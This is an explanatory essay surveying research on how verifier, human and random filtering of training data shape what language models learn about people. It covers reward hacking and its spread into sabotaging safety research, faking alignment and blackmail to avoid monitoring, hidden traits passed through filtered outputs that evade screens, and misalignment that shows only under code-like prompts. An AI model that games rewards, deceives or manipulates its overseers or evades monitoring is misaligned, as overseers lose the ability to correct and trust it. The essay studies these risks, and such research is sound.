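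The third measurement is whether the model's behaviour changes with cues about the user. The builder can adapt Williams and colleagues' test by giving each copy the same theorem with different notes about who is asking, such as a teacher or a programmer in a hurry. Human filtering can teach the model to respond to such cues only if they were present in training. The people who chose proofs for the human set should therefore have had different needs, and each prompt should have included a note about the needs of the person choosing.

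Several explanations could be true at once, but they predict different patterns:

| Hypothesis | Preference between correct proofs | Predicting acceptance | Response to cues about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier adds only correctness | Verifier copies match random copies | Verifier copies match random copies | Verifier copies match random copies |
| Training brings out what the generator already knew | All copies shift, including random ones | Scores rise for all copies | All copies may respond more |
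| Correct proofs tend to be written in a human style | Verifier copies shift, but not between styles that are equally often correct | Scores may rise slightly for verifier copies | No change expected |
| People's choices teach the model what they want | Human copies shift most | Scores rise most for human copies | Human copies change if training included cues |
| Learning to cheat changes conduct towards people | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Verifier copies behave worse if the verifier can be fooled |

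With 500 pairs, the share of pairs in which a copy prefers the favoured proof has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between filters could easily be due to chance.

### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to have trained separate copies of one model on outputs accepted by a verifier, by people or at random, and then measured what each copy learned about people. Several studies have made parts of this comparison, but they measured how well the models did their tasks.

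The closest study is *Dockerless* (2026), which trained coding models on equal sets of 4,000 attempts at programming tasks. One set was chosen at random, another by running tests in real environments, and the third by a learned verifier that judges code without running it. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the random set scored 58.2%, compared with 60.0% for the tests and 60.6% for the learned verifier. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) selected three sets of 1,000 attempts from a single pool, one by programmatic checks, one by a language model's score and one by the average of the two. This design would be useful for comparing a verifier with an AI judge, but it had no set chosen at random or by people.

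Such results are easier to interpret when the training sets being compared are the same size. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), removing attempts that failed a verifier halved the training data and raised a score on harder tasks from 53.2 to 55.4. On easier tasks it made almost no difference (56.0 and 56.4). Without a random set of the same size for comparison, we can't separate the effect of which attempts were removed from the effect of training on less data.

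*MM-DataLoop* (2026) did include that control when it removed suspect examples from the training data of a model that handles images and text. Removing them raised the average benchmark score by 0.49 points, to 62.95. But removing the same number at random raised it to 62.74, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on which examples were removed.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

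In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for a random control. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding the original model's most common answer raised it by 27.1 points, rewarding selected wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the right format by 13.8. When a coin toss decided each reward, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

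A developer who ran only the training with correct rewards would have credited the answer checker with all 29.1 points. The control run with random rewards shows that the checker added only 7.7 points on this test. Someone auditing what a model knows about people could easily make the same mistake, because a change that appears after human filtering might have appeared after any training.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and other spurious rewards did little for the Llama 3 and OLMo2 models tested, and made some of them worse. Even Qwen gained little from these rewards on a 2025 competition written after its training data ended, where its scores changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

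Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were more often correct. Random rewards eventually raised the share above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered the score of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct by 28.6 points.

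Shao and colleagues' 2026 revision explains that random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so random rewards push an answer up as often as down, and without clipping the pushes should cancel. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with probability 0.1 is limited in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. When the team turned clipping off, individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

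Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, concluded instead that spurious rewards mainly help a model retrieve memorized answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that Qwen had seen the problems before. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate fell to zero. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady gains and random ones did not.

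Memorization can't be the whole explanation, since Mao and colleagues' models also improved on synthetic arithmetic. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute gains outside contaminated benchmarks to the model's strength. A model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. They also found that clipping makes a model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve the model.

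Mao and colleagues tested this by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one rose from 13.5% to as much as 80%, while the earlier one never finished above 9.5%. The rewards were identical, so something else about the later checkpoint must have caused the difference. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

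An auditor needs to train the random copies with the same algorithm as the other copies, try more than one base model and use problems newer than the models, but doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends training on spurious rewards as a diagnostic control.

### Traits that pass through correct outputs

A random control shows what training does without a useful verdict, but the outputs may also carry information that no verifier checks for. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can acquire another model's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

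In the main experiment, a model called the teacher was told to love a particular animal and then continued lists of numbers. A program removed everything except properly formatted numbers. A second copy of the same base model, the student, trained on the lists without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 family and, for some animals, the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, including reasoning that the researchers had filtered for correct answers, so a correct answer can carry traces of the model that wrote it.

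The theoretical argument depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance δ from that starting point. Let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJδ. How far that step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

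δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument no longer holds. The result covers a single small step and doesn't show whether the trait will become strong enough to notice.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of what happens inside the network. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. A student that trains on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists learns a similar shift. More than half of the behaviour disappeared when the researchers replaced the student's activity along this direction with the original model's. An auditor could run the same test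 on a direction that predicts human acceptance, to find out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

They also found that some traits do not pass to the student. Adding the vector directly failed to induce a preference for four of the 16 animals, and students did not learn those four preferences from numbers either. Vectors from one model family were unreliable in another, which fits the need for a shared base model.

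Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. With the best add-on size, a Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure was 12.9% when the question came without the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. They could not check whether this explains the GPT results, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

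Selecting training data can give a model a trait even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards naming a chosen animal and left out those that pushed the other way, which changed the animal the model named. This preliminary result matters for the audit because the filter alone supplied the trait. However, ordinary human choices are unlikely to have the same effect by accident, because the useful numbers varied even between training runs of the same model and a person choosing proofs does not make such calculations.

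A self-improvement loop always meets the condition of a shared base, because the model learns from its own earlier versions. Suppose a company trains a model on users' thumbs-up ratings, then has it write proofs to train a fresh copy of the same base model. Lean can reject every wrong proof, but any trace of the ratings in the correct proofs can still reach the new copy. A builder who wants to keep such traces out should generate the proofs with a model that was never trained on the ratings, or at least with one from a different family.

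Because the audit uses one pool of proofs, every copy has the same teacher, and subliminal effects from that teacher should be similar under every filter. These effects are harder to detect in a model that is already trained. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a preference for a particular word could pass to a student even when training ignored that word, and that such traits evade screens based on the shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more promising method, which identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's LoRA parameters, without the training data. It also notes that earlier tests could not distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to mention them. An audit of human preferences needs the same distinction, because a model can represent what people like without adopting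 their preferences.

### When learning to cheat changes how a model treats people

Training a model in a loop with a test suite can change how it treats people, even though nobody rates that behaviour. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tests went on to misbehave elsewhere, in ways the training had not directly rewarded. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research and sometimes pretended to be better aligned than they were.

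The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on the tests, but its misbehaviour did not spread beyond them. Later training on ordinary conversations was less reliable because it left some misbehaviour that appeared only in certain contexts. Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting when training its production models.

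Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems. They gave the model hints about weaknesses in the tests, so they could not measure how often it would find them unaided. Their measures of misbehaviour included whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid monitoring or falsely accuse a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat became worse on these measures, but models trained with the weaknesses fixed or given an inoculation prompt did not. Another outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setting.

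The inoculation result helps explain where the new attitudes came from. Models trained with and without the prompt learned to pass the same faulty tests, but only those without it became more willing to harm people, so the verdicts alone can't account for the difference. According to Jose and Stastny, cheating led to other bad behaviour because the model associated the two before this training, presumably from human writing. A generator that had learned little about people would probably have a weaker association, but nobody seems to have tested one.

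The loop could therefore change the model's behavior without teaching it anything new about people. A builder who measured only how well the probe predicts which outputs people accept could miss the change.

Asking a model about its attitudes may not reveal what it has learned either. Before teaching a model to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief in conversation and defended it in debate. After learning to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

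A misaligned model can also pass standard tests if they don't resemble its training tasks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for an answer laid out like code, 25% were misaligned. The researchers also found a similar weakness after inoculation prompting. A prompt with the same form as the inoculation could trigger misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite, although this was less common when the model trained on its own outputs.

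The builder of a coding model should test it with a note that the user is easily misled, placed in a code comment as well as in an ordinary message. The builder should also compare the effects of training on a leaky test suite and on a repaired one. If the model behaves worse only after training on the leaky suite, it probably learned this from cheating.

This process may start less often with newer models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Less cheating means fewer such examples in training, but even a few can matter. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled that code.

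## Deciding who should filter in a system meant not to model people

A builder who keeps people's verdicts out of training gives up useful information, and so needs a good reason to do it. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, gave the best-known one in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more practical work on advanced AI that contains no human model. At the time, nearly all practical safety proposals relied on such models.

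Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish between what people want on reflection and the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving a plan that looks good after an hour's reading. A human model captures only the procedures. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. A design that looks good probably is good if the system knows nothing about people, but if it has learned what people approve, the design may look good for that reason alone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

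### What an approval is worth

Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and people approve 90% of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones. Then

P(good | approved) = 0.9 / (0.9 + b)

The developers know before any review that half the designs are good. If people approve 20% of the bad designs, an approved design has an 82% chance of being good. If training has taught the system to make bad designs look good, and people now approve 80% of them, that chance falls to 53%. This is so close to the original 50% that the developers learn almost nothing from the review.

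Training on approval may also produce more good designs. If people approve 80% of the bad ones, an approved design is again 82% likely to be good once 80% of all designs are good. But the review then adds only two percentage points, so the developers are relying on the training to have worked, which is what they wanted the review to check. OpenAI was in this position when it judged the flattering version of GPT‑4o partly by users' ratings, after training it on similar ratings.

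A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this weakness, because understanding people doesn't help a prover get a wrong proof accepted. The argument therefore applies only to what people still have to judge, such as whether a theorem is the one they wanted.

### Bugs, manipulation and puzzles

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. Developers might intend a limited task but accidentally build a system that pursues some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences, because a reversed sign in an objective about preferences would set the system against what people want. Their example assumes a fixed objective that nobody can correct later, which is not how developers build today's language models.

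Their point about manipulation doesn't need that assumption. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can predict which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant think only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that manipulates them. They also raise the more speculative risks that outsiders could threaten whatever a system values on people's behalf, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

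They concede that no task is completely free of information about people. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer, especially if it encodes a practical human problem. *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal*, a proposal for using narrow provers in AI research, suggests that this may matter little, because a prover is trained to answer questions and gains almost nothing from working out what they imply about the people asking.

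That seems right for most clues, but not all. If engineers mostly ask about circuits that work, a prover can save time by trying to prove each statement before trying to disprove it. A prover that does this has learned something about engineers, but nothing that would help it deceive them.

### Discarding a system instead of correcting it

Developers can bring human judgement back in without training on it. If they dislike what a system produces in testing, they will change it and try again, and after enough versions they may end up with one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection between whole systems much weaker than selection during training, because it happens far less often.

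*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post from March 2025, illustrates the difference with a calculation. Suppose 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers train 100 systems with methods picked at random, nine aligned and nine misaligned systems pass. If they discard each system that fails and keep the first that passes, they get an aligned one half the time.

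Now suppose they penalize failing the test during training. The post assumes that a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass, and training will probably make that change. Nearly every system would then pass, and only 10% would be aligned, as before. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do.

Discarding systems is expensive. With these figures, the developers would train five or six systems on average before one passed. The approach also depends on having a decent test and some methods that work. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the chance that a passing system is aligned is 2%. One reader objected that the methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them helps less.

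Real developers also use the last result to choose what to try next, rather than picking methods at random, and this moves them closer to training on the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree. It recommends holding some checks in reserve and using others in training. A builder can at least record how often a human review led to a new version. A few decisions to keep or discard a model add only a few bits of human judgement, but a live product can collect thousands of verdicts in an hour.

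### What overseeing a system's reasoning teaches it

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, debated the proposal with Garrabrant in February 2021. Shah initially thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who gives the feedback. On this view, a system that people train to do physics will mostly learn physics, while one that writes advertisements has to learn about people no matter who trains it.

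During the conversation they agreed on a qualification, that feedback on a system's reasoning teaches it more about people than feedback on its results. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, because a predicted orbit is either right or wrong. But nobody has a standard for good reasoning that is independent of human judgement, so people who correct a system's reasoning also teach it about themselves. Shah guessed that correcting the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. In a sales system it might add 1%, since the task already requires so much information about people.

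Shah still wanted oversight of the system's reasoning. A system trained only on results has to discover its own way of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to check. It could give right answers throughout training by reasoning in a way that fails later. A builder who gives up this oversight to keep the system ignorant of people may therefore lose more safety than that ignorance provides.

Garrabrant accepted that this was a danger and did not claim to know which risk was greater. His main reason had changed since 2019. He now thought that, with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people was doing so honestly or to manipulate them, so a ban on all reasoning about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Shah was more optimistic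 about oversight, which explained much of their disagreement.

Shah also doubted that keeping a system ignorant of people would protect them for long. A science system somewhat more capable than people would probably fail to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. A vastly more capable one with goals might seek more resources, investigate the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people.

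Shah's worry about unsupervised reasoning applies less to a theorem prover than to a physics system. Lean checks every step of a finished proof by a public rule, which provides some oversight of the process without revealing anything about people. It doesn't check how the model chose those steps or any notes the model wrote in ordinary language along the way. A builder who wants people to correct those notes has to accept Shah's trade, because the corrections would reveal something about people.

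### Who specifies the task

A system that can't infer what people want needs somebody to tell it exactly. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection themselves. Even if they had a superb theorem prover that knew nothing about people, a person or another system without a human model would still have to turn a vague wish for a better future into theorems. Explicit specifications also tend to leave out things people care about, which is why many researchers want systems to infer the rest.

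Shah thought this was nearly fatal to the proposal as a general plan. He put the chance of success with human oversight more than a hundred times higher. But he favoured steering AI towards science and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where a system has more reason to learn about people.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* starts from the observation that when provers set their own tasks, they tend to invent theorems that are artificially complex and not fundamental. It proposes to correct this by measuring the theorems' diversity, which a program can do without consulting people.

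The most encouraging evidence comes from *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026). The paper's system starts with three axioms of propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if") and one rule of inference. It has no human text, theorem library or training problems. Whenever its search proves a formula, even while aiming at another, it keeps that formula as a goal and learns to prove it again.

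After each long stretch of training, the system adds some of its theorems to its toolkit as lemmas, results it can cite in a single step. It drops any theorem that is only a special case of another. It then gives priority to those it has trouble proving again, which it estimates by

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

A theorem proved in one of ten attempts scores 0.17, and one proved in nine of ten scores 0.83. The harder theorem gets priority because citing it saves more work.

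The system found tens of thousands of theorems and proved problems from a human-written benchmark not used in its training. Outside language models also proved more when Ota and colleagues gave them the system's lemmas. So a program can find results that help with people's problems without learning what people want. However, propositional logic is a very small domain, in which a truth table can settle any statement. And a lemma's usefulness in other proofs doesn't show which theorems are worth proving for a purpose outside logic.

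### Four filters for a hardware prover

Checking chip designs is a promising use for a prover that knows little about people, because engineers can state much of what they need precisely. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful means of controlling hostile AI, since even the most capable system can't prove a false theorem. It describes data centres whose chips would run only AI programs with a safety certificate.

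Suppose two processors on a chip share one memory, and a circuit called an arbiter controls which of them can use it. An engineer asks the prover to show that the arbiter never lets both use the memory at once. An arbiter that never lets either processor use the memory satisfies this requirement, and Lean accepts the proof. The engineer also needed to require that every request eventually succeeds.

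| Filter | What it reveals about people | Errors that get through | Tasks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | Nothing beyond the tasks and the starting model | Missing or wrong requirements, and faults the formal model of the chip leaves out | Proving requirements that someone has fully specified |
| Verifier in training, outside review | Nothing, unless reviews change the training tasks or the choice of model | Gaps that the reviewers miss | The same proofs, with a human check before use |
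| Verifier, then people, both in training | Which valid results engineers prefer | No invalid proofs, but gaps that engineers have come to overlook | Also readable proofs and draft requirements |
| People only | What engineers approve, including their mistakes | Convincing but invalid proofs, and the same gaps | Anything people can judge, including work nobody can formalize |

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* describes an extreme form of the verifier-only design. The system proves a statement, disproves it or gives up, and a program checks the answer and hides the proof from people. People would ask only questions that have one right answer and for which a lie can be caught, so that the system could not choose an answer to serve any aim of its own. In the arbiter's case, the engineer would learn only that the statement is true. Hiding the proof prevents it from carrying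 a persuasive message, but it also means nobody discovers that the arbiter blocks both processors.

With outside review, engineers simulate the arbiter, notice that neither processor ever reaches the memory, and add the missing requirement for this chip. The prover has not been trained on what satisfies engineers, so their judgement remains fairly independent of it. Adding the corrected requirement to the prover's training tasks would weaken this independence, because the prover would learn from it what the engineers learned in the review. The company could avoid this by never training on reviewed chips, but the prover would then get no practice on the requirements that engineers most often forget.

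If engineers have to read the proofs, it makes sense during training to have them filter the ones the verifier accepts. They could choose the clearest of several valid proofs, and the prover would learn their taste. The proofs they choose would still be valid, so the main drawback is that the prover would learn more about people.

The risk is much greater if the same system also drafts the requirements from a description in ordinary English. Suppose half of its drafts are complete, and engineers approve 90% of the complete ones and 20% of the incomplete ones. Training on those approvals might teach it to write lists that look thorough, with a dozen detailed requirements about simultaneous access and none about whether a processor ever gets its turn. If engineers come to approve 80% of the incomplete lists, only 53% of approved lists are complete. Lean can't detect the missing requirements,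 because it only checks proofs of the requirements on the list.

There is little reason to have people filter the proofs without a verifier, since wrong proofs that convince engineers can then come to dominate the training data, as in the earlier example. People do have to judge questions that nobody can formalize, such as whether a chip's settings suit its users, but a system that handles such questions needs some model of people anyway.

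For the hardware prover, outside review looks best. It takes engineers' time, but it catches errors that Lean can't and keeps the engineers' verdicts out of training. If the company also wants help drafting requirements, it can use a separate language model, much as Gemini handled translation for AlphaProof. That model will contain a lot of information about people, so the company shouldn't train it on engineers' approvals of its drafts if those approvals are also the main safeguard.

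### When the starting model has read human text

The table compares only the information about people that the filters add. If the hardware prover starts from a general language model, it will already contain a great deal of that information under all four designs. Most strong provers now start that way, so avoiding human models may no longer be feasible.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, from February 2026, suggests that AI assistants can't easily avoid modelling people. A model that learns to predict human text has to simulate the people and characters in it, and Anthropic compares such a model to an author who can write many characters. Later training mostly refines one of those characters into the assistant. Anthropic regards human-like behaviour as the default and would not know how to train an assistant without it. The company is less sure that this account will hold as training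 after the text-prediction stage grows. A prover that outputs only Lean tactics doesn't play an assistant, but if it was first trained on the same text, it probably learned to simulate the same people.

Developers could first try to remove the relevant text from the training data. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing harmful knowledge this way shows promise and seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But the data sets are so large that developers can hardly be sure they have removed everything. Knowledge of people would be far harder to remove than knowledge of weapons, because almost every text shows something about what its author wanted, including computer code, through its comments and variable names.

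Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work at LawZero, a group trying to build a highly intelligent system with no goals of its own. In *The Scientist AI*, they accept that such a system needs human text and will learn from it how people use language to pursue their aims. To address this, they propose rewriting the training data so that each claim has a source. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a statement that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true and informative about Ptolemy.

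The system would then predict what people do without preferring any outcome, because its training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions. LawZero is still building it. The training requires accurate answers about what would happen if the system gave a different prediction, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting them is still an open problem. If the project succeeds, a system could understand people without a reason to manipulate them, and builders would have less need to keep it ignorant of them.

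Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. Systems like that of Ota and colleagues show that "not at all" is possible in a small formal domain, but there is no comparable example of a prover strong enough for industrial chip design. Shah's view that systems model people to varying degrees fits current provers better. A company could train a prover mainly on formal proofs and machine-generated circuits, accept some loss of ability, and get one that models people only a little.

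If the company chooses a general language model instead, it can't assume the prover has learned nothing about people. Outside review still helps, because it doesn't train the prover to win engineers' approval. But the prover may have already learned how to do that from its training text, so engineers should use Lean to check every requirement they can state formally and save their own judgement for whether the list of requirements is complete.
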